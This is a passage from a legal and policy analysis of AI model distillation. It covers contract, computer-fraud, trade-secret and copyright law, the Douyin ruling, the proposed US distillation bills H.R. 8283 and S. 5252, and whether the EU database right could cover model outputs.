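OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. A customer who does so has probably broken a contract, but it is much less clear what the developer could win. Hulse and colleagues doubt whether a court would award lost profits or stop the distiller from using the finished student model. The distiller has paid for its tokens, so the developer's loss lies in later sales to customers who chose the student instead, and the developer would have to show which sales those were. They also consider trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with another person's property. eBay used it in 2000 against a company that automatically collected its auction listings. The claim usually requires harm to the computers themselves, and distillation seldom slows a large developer's service.

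Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that the restrictions in AI developers' terms of use are enforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they observed that customers constantly broke these terms and that developers closed accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction. They suggested that developers held back because neither outputs nor weights are likely to be protected by copyright, so a developer may own nothing it can license. They thought courts were even less likely to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses.

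Their doubts rest partly on copyright pre-emption. The Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts commonly treat the displaced area as wider than the area copyright protects, because otherwise a state could restore exclusive control over material that Congress had left free for everyone. A promise not to copy unprotected text might therefore be unenforceable as an attempt to create a private copyright.

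American courts disagree about whether a company can use contract terms to restrict the copying of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of uncopyrighted telephone listings, because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who accept it. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim against Google by Genius, a website whose terms prohibited commercial copying, over Google's display of lyrics from the site. In 2024, a California judge dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected X users' public posts, partly because X was trying to control material that belonged to the users or to nobody.

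Developers can argue that their terms go beyond copying, because a ban on training a rival model restricts what customers do with text that they may copy and publish freely. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce the ban against a direct customer, while one that follows the Genius decision might not. For now, the terms are most useful as grounds for closing accounts, which developers can do without going to court.

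### Getting round a block

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime, and sometimes grounds for a civil suit, to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Until 2021, some courts applied it to people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The justices held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits, and that an improper purpose is not enough. A customer who opens an account under their own name, pays for Claude and trains a model on the answers has broken Anthropic's terms but probably not this law.

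The legal position changes once the developer has blocked someone. Sokhansanj considers the Act the most promising basis for legal action against mass distillation, because distillers often evade bans. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. An earlier civil case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), more closely resembles distillation. Power Ventures, which combined users' social-media accounts, switched internet addresses to keep using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Act.

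The networks of replacement accounts that Anthropic described in February would probably meet this test, if Anthropic could prove who controlled them. The Act would be harder to apply to a proxy service's customer who never dealt with Anthropic or learned of any ban. Compensation would also be small compared with the harm developers allege. In *Van Buren*, the justices read the Act's definition of loss as focused on technological harm, such as the cost of investigating a breach and repairing the system. That definition would not obviously cover the value of a capability that a rival now sells. Even that compensation would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, which helps explain why some bills pending in Congress rely on sanctions.

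### Stolen weights

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret much better than outputs do. Beck Reed Riden says that frontier weights and the methods used to train them "comfortably satisfy" it. They are valuable because rivals do not have them, and developers guard them closely. An owner can seek damages and an injunction under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The 1996 Act can apply to conduct abroad if someone commits part of the offence in the United States. Hacking into a developer's servers to copy the weights would also plainly violate computer-fraud law.

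Suing the company that benefits can still be difficult. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had left to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he had admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present. xAI also sued OpenAI, but federal judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in June 2026. As Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains, she found no facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged thefts by former xAI employees. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used the secrets. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that the secrets ended up in OpenAI's models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Proof should be easier if a rival runs an unaltered copy of stolen weights, but further training changes the weights.

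Trade-secret protection may also end when the information becomes public. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A person who leaks weights this way can be liable for the loss, and so can people who download them knowing where they came from. But once thousands of people have copies, a court may find that the weights are no longer secret. The developer's rights against the public are then much weaker than its rights against a thief who keeps the weights private.

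### Copyright in weights and open-weight licences

Meta responded to the leak with copyright takedown notices, which assumed that it owned a copyright in the weights. Whether anyone can own one is unsettled. Copyright covers the training program, which people wrote, but the program calculates the weights, and no person chooses any of them. A developer could argue that the weights embody its staff's creative choices about data and design, much as a compiled program embodies its source code. But a compiler translates an existing text, and weights are not a translation of anything the staff wrote. The reasoning that denied Thaler a copyright also makes this argument difficult, though the argument would be easier to make than a claim to own the answers.

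Hulse and colleagues add that even a valid copyright in the teacher model would probably not cover a student model distilled from it, because the student has its own weights. Such a copyright would help mainly against people who copied the weights file itself.

The uncertainty over whether copyright covers model weights affects companies that publish them. An open-weight licence may forbid certain uses or require users to credit the developer. If copyright covers the weights, anyone who copies them needs the licence, and a person who breaks its conditions may be infringing. If it does not, the licence is only a contract, which binds those who accepted it but perhaps not someone who got the same file elsewhere. The developer would have no trade-secret claim either, since it published the weights itself.

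### Whether weights contain other people's works

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it learned from. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled for the German music-rights society GEMA, finding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that also appeared in ChatGPT's answers. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photo agency's pictures.

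Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that weights store statistical relationships, not files. For some works, these relationships are so strong that the model can reproduce long passages almost word for word. American courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work, but Lemley and Cooper expect them to find one only where someone can extract the work in a straightforward way. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these disputes, including Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI, but says he had no such clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper find the result they predict unsatisfying as policy, which makes it less likely that they are simply arguing for one side.

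"Straightforward" will be hard to define. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers trained commercial models further on an innocent-looking task, expanding plot summaries into full text. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books, though they had produced almost none of the text before. The books were apparently already in the weights, but an ordinary customer could not have extracted them.

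A finding that weights contain copies would weaken a developer's own claims. Under the Copyright Act, protection for a work that uses existing copyrighted material does not extend to any part that uses the material unlawfully. A developer that claimed copyright in its weights might therefore first have to show that it trained on the books lawfully. Lemley and Cooper also point out that every new copy of such a model, including one a company downloads to its own server, could infringe the original authors' rights, subject to a fair-use defence. In that case, the owner of an open-weight model would have no right to distribute the weights it licenses.

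### The Beijing ruling on parameters

A Chinese court has protected a model's weights without deciding whether they have copyright. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, developed a video filter that turned people into comic-book characters. It accused Yiruike, which ran a rival camera app, of using Douyin's model in a similar filter. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin under China's law against unfair competition. The court treated the model's structure and parameters as a legally protected business interest because Douyin had invested in developing them. It found that Yiruike had taken them instead of training its own.

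Yiruike lost because the two models were so alike in their structure and parameters. A distilled student has its own parameters and often its own structure, so the ruling would not obviously help Anthropic against MiniMax, even in a Chinese court. But it shows that a court can protect a published product's weights against a competitor that copies them, without giving the developer a right against everyone. The EU database right might also apply to weights, depending on whether a model counts as a database.

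| Law | Outputs | Weights | People who agreed to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably none for the developer; customers may own their own contributions | Unsettled | Binds them, if copyright exists |
| Patent | Possible for distillation from a novel teacher, but untested | Possible for designs and training methods | Binds them in countries where the developer has a patent |
| Trade secret | Weak for visible answers; stronger for hidden reasoning traces | Strong until publication | Binds those who knew, or had reason to know, of the improper taking |
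| Contract | Breach likely, but enforceability and remedies doubtful | Covers licensees and anyone with a duty of confidence | Does not bind them |
| US computer-fraud law | Covers evasion of a block, but not a mere breach of terms | Covers hacking | Binds those who take part in the unauthorised access |
| Chinese unfair-competition law | No ruling on distillation in the Douyin case | Protected Douyin's structure and parameters against copying | Binds competitors that act unfairly |

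## The proposals for new protection

Existing law gives a developer little help against someone who trains on its outputs without lying to get them. Lawmakers could fill that gap by giving developers a new right to enforce in court, but the main American proposals of 2026 would leave developers' legal rights unchanged. They would instead have the government strengthen defences against foreign companies that extract models and, in some cases, punish those companies.

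### Rights that developers could enforce

An exclusive right in outputs or weights, which would bind everyone, would be the biggest change. The main American measures on distillation are four bills in Congress and a White House memorandum, and none of them would create such a right. OpenAI would benefit from one, but its November post supported a sanctions law. Hulse and colleagues come closer by recommending patents, though patents are an existing exclusive right.

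A misappropriation claim would be narrower. It lets a business stop a competitor from taking the product of its investment but leaves everyone else free to use it. American lawyers trace the idea to *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). International News Service had copied the Associated Press's reports from bulletin boards and early newspapers on the East Coast and wired them to its own customers further west. The Supreme Court stopped the copying. Although nobody can own the news, it held that the Associated Press had a "quasi property" in its reports against a rival agency, but not against the public. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge, once its holder has shared it, is generally "free as the air to common use".

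Some states still allow a version of this claim. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Second Circuit limited it to time-sensitive information that is costly to gather, where a direct competitor's free-riding would threaten the existence or quality of the original product. Under that test, Anthropic might have a claim against MiniMax, or against a rival that bought transcripts from a data vendor, but not against a university. Anthropic would also have to prove the threat to its product, which is hard for a developer still spending heavily on its next model. The Beijing court's Douyin ruling similarly protected investment against a competitor, but none of the four bills does so.

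Congress could also treat distillation as trade-secret theft, as the think tank IAPS proposes in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Under its proposed amendment to the main House bill on distillation, any foreign company that the government identified as an extractor would count as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. That would help make the company eligible for sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The government would not have to show that a model's answers were secret, and no court has settled whether they are. The amendment would not give developers a new legal claim.

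### What the House bill forbids

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It covers closed models with American owners. Its central term is "model extraction attack", which means extracting such a model's capabilities without authorisation to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

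- It gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses false or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Under the definition, breaching the terms is enough to count as an attack. A customer who signs up under their real name, pays in full and evades nothing still commits one by training a model that the terms prohibit. The definition sets no minimum number of queries and does not require harm or competition between the new model and the old one.

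Investigators usually cannot see what a distiller does with the answers, so the bill lets the government infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, a focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on some of the same signs in February. They are good evidence against campaigns on that scale, but weaker evidence against someone who tests every new release for security flaws, because that person also sends many queries on one subject. The government would still have to show evasion, false credentials or a breach of terms.

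The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception, or has the owner's express consent. It has no separate exception for academic research or security testing.

Penalties apply only to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. Companies located or headquartered in China or Russia qualify, as do companies under their control. So does any foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack. A Canadian company could therefore become an entity of concern just by breaking a developer's terms. This is much broader than CNAS's definition, which covers foreign adversaries.

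The government would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks and who had supplied false accounts, and another 30 to report to Congress. The government would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming those responsible for attacks in the past year. A committee of several agencies would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The President could also block a company's property in the United States or held by Americans, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

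The committee must vote within 210 days of enactment, but the required vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment ends. If the assessment took its full 180 days, the vote would cover 30 days of conduct and none of the campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed so far. The President could still block the property of companies identified for earlier attacks.

### Public penalties for breaking private terms

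Under H.R. 8283, a developer's contract would help determine whom the government may punish. If Anthropic widened its terms to forbid training any model, more foreign customers could count as extraction attackers without any action by Congress. The bill also does not settle whether anyone can own outputs, since contractual rights alone can make a person a model's "owner." In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of terms as hacking. The bill would again attach federal consequences to such a breach, though only for foreigners and through sanctions instead of hacking charges.

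The bill would not give the developer a property right. The developer could not use it to sue the distiller, charge for a licence or have a court stop the use of the student model. The outputs would be unrestricted, so a third party who found them online could train on them. Even a company that knowingly bought transcripts from a vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, might fall outside the bill, because it applies only if "such querying" breaks a rule, and the buyer may not have queried anything.

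The penalties under blocking sanctions would go further than those under a property right. A patent owner can usually stop only the infringing use, whereas blocking sanctions would freeze all of the distiller's property within US jurisdiction. Americans who wilfully dealt with a blocked company could face up to 20 years in prison. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, 2026) notes that sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

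In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects to making sanctions depend on terms of service. These terms are private agreements that vary between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little security risk. She supports the bill but wants its definition to require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Her change would still cover the false accounts and repeated prompts that Anthropic described in February, so the sponsors would lose little by accepting it.

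### Four cases

A Chinese laboratory that uses thousands of false accounts to query Claude satisfies all three conditions and is an entity of concern because of its location. A foreign reseller that knowingly supplies it with accounts to evade Anthropic's geographic limits would be a "fraudulent account network provider" and would risk the same Entity List vote and sanctions. An American reseller would not, because the term covers only foreign entities. The bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations so that they can access the internet for free expression.

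The outcome is less clear for a Dutch university that pays for an account under its own name and trains a small model on the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models, so the university could argue that a small research model doesn't compete with anyone. If that argument failed, the university would have committed an extraction attack, which would make it an entity of concern. The government would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the university would depend on officials choosing not to. It would probably be safe if it had used only a dataset of outputs that somebody else had posted online.

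Suppose an American start-up runs a customer-service assistant on Claude, saves the conversations and uses them to train a cheaper replacement. If this breaks Anthropic's terms, it meets the bill's definition of an extraction attack, which doesn't depend on nationality. But the government could not list or sanction the start-up under the bill because it is not foreign, and Anthropic would have only its contract claim. A company incorporated and run in Canada could face sanctions for the same conduct.

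A safety researcher in Britain who sends a closed model thousands of dangerous requests only to record its responses is outside the definition, because the purpose is not to build or improve another model. Officials might still infer otherwise from the volume and focus of the queries. But safety research often involves training a model, such as a small one that learns to recognise harmful answers. If the developer's terms forbade that, the researcher would need the developer's consent to stay within the law, even when the research might embarrass the developer.

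### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April. According to IAPS, the committee adopted a technical amendment by Huizenga that gave the Commerce Department the work originally assigned to the State Department, including the assessment and the public list. Huizenga offered the whole bill again in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). This version also assigned the work to Commerce, kept the definition of an extraction attack and did not include the trade-secret provision that IAPS had proposed.

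The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 8283 as a separate bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the government should still pass it. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, the main one being a ban on selling advanced chips to China. If H.R. 8283 is not in the final package, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

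The Senate has its own version, S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it on 5 August with Republican Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Hagerty's office, describes the bill as authorising export controls and sanctions, but the bill's text requires them.

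| | H.R. 8283, June version | S. 5252 (BLADE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee votes on companies identified for later attacks | Commerce must add every company identified as an attacker |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Waiver | None needed, as sanctions are optional | The President may waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this serves the national interest |
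| Conduct that must break a rule | "Such querying" | "Such extraction", which might cover bought transcripts |
| People who count as American | Not defined | Citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States |
| Last known step | Huizenga's amendment of 16 June | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, on 5 August |

The Senate's wider definition of an American would protect a foreign safety researcher working in California, but its mandatory penalties would increase the risk to one in London. Once the government had identified someone as an attacker, even for a breach of terms alone, only the President could spare them the penalties. Just Security defends the House's optional sanctions on diplomatic grounds, arguing that a Chinese laboratory has a reason to stop distilling and negotiate if the President can delay or drop sanctions.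 Optional sanctions also reduce the risk to researchers, though Just Security does not make that argument.

### The White House, the committees and the NIST bill

On 23 April 2026, the day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios signed a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4. Just Security quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, including making open-weight models. The memorandum creates no offence or penalty. IAPS criticised it for not naming the legal powers the administration would use and for ignoring the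 link between distillation and access to American chips.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the kind of information-sharing that NSTM-4 promised, but penalties have come more slowly. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

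The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which is a stronger claim than the public experiments and cost estimates can support. Its recommendations, grouped under five headings, call for building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, finding out which models American organisations run, sharing threat information, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The report devotes about five pages to threat information and defences and about one to penalties. It is advice to Congress and has no legal force.

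The joint report also casts some doubt on the value of the Entity List. It says that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, is already on the list, and that NIST, the federal standards agency, identified Zhipu's newest open-weight model as the most capable yet released for cyberattacks. The listing may have held Zhipu back, but it did not prevent the company from developing that model.

The mildest of the four bills is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among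 developers of open models. The bill would also set up a roundtable of government and industry to develop standards for using AI in cyber defence. By early December, there was no public sign of progress on the bill.

Whitesides also sponsors the fourth bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, announced it in July. The bill would let developers share more information about attacks. Just Security explains that they currently hold back for fear of breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

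### Why the sponsors want these bills, and the replies

Most sponsors cite national security and theft. Huizenga told the Michigan radio station WIRX that distillation was the "new frontier of Chinese economic coercion and theft of U.S. intellectual property". FDD Action endorsed his bill in June 2026, arguing that distillation lets Chinese companies get around American controls on chip exports. John Moolenaar, the bill's original cosponsor, said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026) that China steals models because it is behind. Whitesides told Johnson that each month China is delayed gives another month to build safeguards.

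Harrigan comes closest to an argument about investment. He told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind the United States and "for 5 to 10% of the spend, they can just distill and steal". He argued that China could then use the money it had saved to overtake the United States when the American market faltered. The percentage is doubtful, since the outputs may cost less than that but replace only part of the work of building a model. Harrigan's bill would use voluntary guidance to make distillation harder and would give investors no new legal claim.

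In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) agrees that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud, but thinks it already has the legal means to do so. He opposes sanctions on distillation itself, because every developer uses it and nobody can reliably stop customers from turning a model's answers into training data. He also expects action against extraction to slow Chinese progress, not stop it. Maldonado thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law is probably too weak against state-linked campaigns. They disagree less than this suggests, because Fedasiuk's main remedy is sanctions, while Maldonado is writing about laws that courts enforce.

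The public list is more contentious. Maldonado warns that it would probably rest on accusations by AI companies that nobody had independently checked, so the government might name the wrong organisation. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. The bill, however, would bar officials from publishing a developer's confidential information without its permission, so a listed company might be unable to see the account records behind the accusation. Just Security sees the list as an improvement on current practice, in which the government often sanctions companies on evidence it never discloses.

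H.R. 8283 would probably affect few organisations at first. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and entities. It estimates that carrying out the bill would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. The bill's main practical addition may be its requirement that officials assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. Just Security acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. However, developers would share their records voluntarily, and those with the most to gain from a finding of serious harm would supply much of the evidence.

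## How the EU database right works and whether it could cover a model

None of the American bills would let a developer stop people it has no contract with from using its outputs. The closest example of such an exclusive right is the EU database right, which since 1996 has let companies that invest in a database stop others from copying it, even without a contract. Sganga (2023), in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, calls it a worldwide novelty and the most disputed provision of the law that created it. The arguments that persuaded the EU to adopt it closely resemble the ones AI developers make today, but courts have since interpreted the right in a way that would probably exclude most model outputs.

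### Why the EU created it

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) required every member state to introduce the database right. In the preamble, the legislators argued that a database takes a lot of money and labour to make, but others can copy it "at a fraction of the cost". Anthropic makes almost the same argument about distillation. The legislators also saw a "very great imbalance" between investment in Europe and in the largest database-producing countries elsewhere. They predicted that Europe would not get the investment it needed without stable and uniform protection.

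Copyright was not enough to protect databases from copying, because it covers a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the EU Court of Justice in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), explained that this is rare because a useful database has to be as complete as possible and in an obvious order, such as alphabetical or chronological. Even when a database did have copyright, a competitor could copy the contents and rearrange them by computer without infringing it. A common European law against unfair competition might have prohibited such copying, but there wasn't one.

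### What the right covers

The directive defines a database as a collection of "independent works, data or other materials" that someone has arranged systematically and whose items users can access individually. The European Commission's *EU copyright law* gives collections of court cases, listings of advertisements and databases of scientific publications as examples. Collections on paper also count. A film is not a database, although it consists of thousands of separate images. The right also doesn't cover the software that runs a database.

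The maker must show a substantial investment of money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the database's contents. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which rules out subcontractors. The right arises without registration, and the maker can sell or license it.

The maker can then prohibit extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction, which has a narrower meaning here than in the dispute over AI, is transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium. Re-utilisation is making all or a substantial part available to the public. Taking a few entries is normally lawful, but taking small parts repeatedly and systematically is not if it conflicts with the maker's normal use of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests. A copier can also infringe by taking the contents from an intermediary instead of the original database.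 For a developer whose outputs reach rivals through data vendors, this would be the most important feature of the right.

Protection lasts for 15 years, counted from the January after the maker completes the database. If the maker publishes it within that time, the 15 years start again from the January after publication. A database completed in 2027 and published in 2030 would have protection until the end of 2045. A substantial new investment, which may be a thorough check of the contents, gives the resulting database its own 15-year term, so a company that keeps investing may never lose protection. Even one term would be several times longer than the commercial life of any current AI model.

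The exceptions are fairly narrow. Lawful users of a published database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove this right. Member states may also allow people to take substantial parts for non-commercial teaching or research, public security, legal proceedings, or, if the database is on paper, private use. In 2019 the European Union added exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, research organisations can rely on one of these exceptions even if the owner objects, while commercial developers can rely on the other only if the owner has not reserved its rights.

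The right also belongs by default only to EU nationals and residents, and to companies formed under a member state's law and based in the EU. Companies with only a registered office in the EU need a genuine and continuing link to a member state's economy. Makers elsewhere qualify only if their country has an agreement with the EU, which the legislators meant to offer only to countries with comparable protection. The United States has no such agreement, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not qualify, but Mistral, a French developer, could. The directive refers to "makers or rightholders", so an American company might try assigning its rights to a European subsidiary, but it may never have had any rights to assign.

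### Creating data does not count

The European Court of Justice greatly reduced the right's reach in four judgments on 9 November 2004. Three concerned betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece that had used the match schedules of the top English and Scottish football leagues without a licence from Fixtures Marketing, which licensed the schedules abroad. In the fourth, the British Horseracing Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for showing the Board's race data online. William Hill had taken the data from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the Board's database.

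The Court held that investment in "obtaining" contents means the resources spent on finding and collecting existing materials, not on creating them. Football leagues create the fixture data when they decide who will play whom, and listing the fixtures costs them almost nothing more. Correcting the list after a postponement is not a substantial investment either. The fixture list was a database, but the database right did not protect it. Companies that create their own data can still qualify if they show a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting it that is separate from the cost of creating it.

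The Horseracing Board had spent much more. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, puts the cost of maintaining its database at about £4 million a year, with around 80 employees. Nobody disputed that the law protected the database as a whole. But William Hill had used only the details of races and the horses running in them, which the Board produced by organising the races. The Court treated even the Board's checks on owners, horses and jockeys before a race as part of creating the data. Since the details required no investment separate from creating them, they were not a "substantial part" of the database. William Hill took some every race day, but the Court saw no possibility that these small amounts would add up to a substantial part.

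When the case returned to England, the Board argued that it had been collecting facts that already existed, since the owners had already decided to run their horses. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2005. The judges held that only the Board could provide the official list of runners, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB in *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*.

This exception for created data is meant to protect competition. A rival can compile its own restaurant guide by visiting the restaurants, but it cannot produce its own official fixture list, because that information comes only from the league. Szpunar explained that excluding the cost of creation stops whoever created information from monopolising it. In a study for the Commission, *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018) call this avoiding "sole source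 data situations". They found that database makers favoured protecting created data and users opposed it. In their own legal analysis, they favoured keeping the distinction between created and obtained data, which they thought was becoming more important as machines generated more data.

### Contracts, search engines and connected machines

The Court of Justice of the EU later held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that the owner of an unprotected database can restrict its users by contract as far as national law allows. PR Aviation ran a price-comparison website that automatically took flight data from Ryanair's site, although it had ticked a box accepting terms that banned this. Dutch judges found that Ryanair had not shown the substantial investment in the data that the database right requires. PR Aviation argued that the directive's guarantees for lawful users still overrode Ryanair's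 terms. The Court rejected this because the guarantees apply only to protected databases.

PR Aviation objected that this would let a database owner without the right restrict users more than an owner with it could. The Court replied that the right has the advantage of arising automatically, without a contract. That is a real advantage because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Elvinger Hoss, a Luxembourg law firm, notes that Ryanair's terms would not have applied to someone who took its data from the comparison site instead. Fisher and colleagues report that most groups they consulted wanted the ruling reversed, although they had barely noticed any effect so far. Users and experts feared that contracts could stop scientists from reusing data.

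Under the ruling, a database right in outputs could give AI developers a claim against strangers but weaken their control over their own customers. If outputs have no database right, the directive does not interfere with a contractual ban on using them to train competing models. If they did have the right, a European customer might be free to use insubstantial parts of a published collection for any purpose, including training a rival, unless this harmed the developer's normal business. A contract term forbidding that use would be void.

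*CV-Online*, in which Szpunar gave his opinion, limited the right in another way. CV-Online ran a large Latvian job site. Melons ran a search engine that copied advertisements from several such sites, let people search them together and linked each result to the original. The Court found that this was both extraction and re-utilisation, but that CV-Online could forbid it only if it endangered CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment. The judges wanted a fair balance between makers and the users and competitors who want access to the information or could build innovative products from it.

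In 2013 the Court had been much more protective, ruling against a search engine for used cars without requiring harm, or a risk of harm, to the database maker's investment. Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns*, a legal commentary, calls the 2021 decision a significant shift. Copies that merely feed off the original will probably still infringe, but makers now have to prove such harm or risk, which may be difficult. CV-Online, for example, said it was losing visitors, and therefore income from employers, to services like Melons, but Szpunar thought this purely hypothetical without firm evidence. He also observed that CV-Online let Google index its site but objected to a specialist rival, and that it had its own job search engine. The Court left the final decision to the Latvian judges.

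Lawmakers then removed some machine-generated data from the right. The European Union's Data Act, whose rules began to apply in September 2025, gives people access to data from the connected products they use, such as cars and appliances with sensors. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data that such a product or a related service obtains or generates, so that manufacturers cannot use the right to block users' access. EU Law Analysis (2024) notes that the Act limits the right without expressly amending the 1996 directive.

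Instead of excluding machine-generated data from the database right, legislators could have counted the cost of generating it as a qualifying investment. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), written by outside researchers, considered this option, which would have undone the 2004 rulings for such data. One reason for excluding the data was that companies might need no further incentive to produce it. The same reasoning applies to a model's individual answers, because customers pay for them. Developers would reply that they need the incentive to train the model, before they have any answers to sell.

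Article 43 of the Data Act probably does not apply to chatbots, because it covers only connected products and their related services. A court might stretch the preamble's reference to "other machine-generated data" to include a model's answers. But the preamble leaves the database right available for data outside the Act, and it excludes from the Act anything a virtual assistant produces that is unrelated to using a connected product. The Act covers a spoken request to turn on a car's heating, but almost certainly not Claude's answer to a programming question.

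### Whether outputs would qualify

A developer's log of past conversations is probably a database, because most answers are useful separately and staff can look them up by customer or date. But a distiller usually prompts the model for new answers instead of copying the log. The developer could argue that it stores each answer as it sends it, so the distiller receives part of the log. Even if a court accepted this, the developer would need a qualifying investment.

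Most of a model developer's spending goes into building and running a system that writes answers, which looks like investment in creating data. Logging the answers costs little. Fisher and colleagues thought that databases made with AI seemed to fall outside the database right because generating the database is so closely tied to creating its contents.

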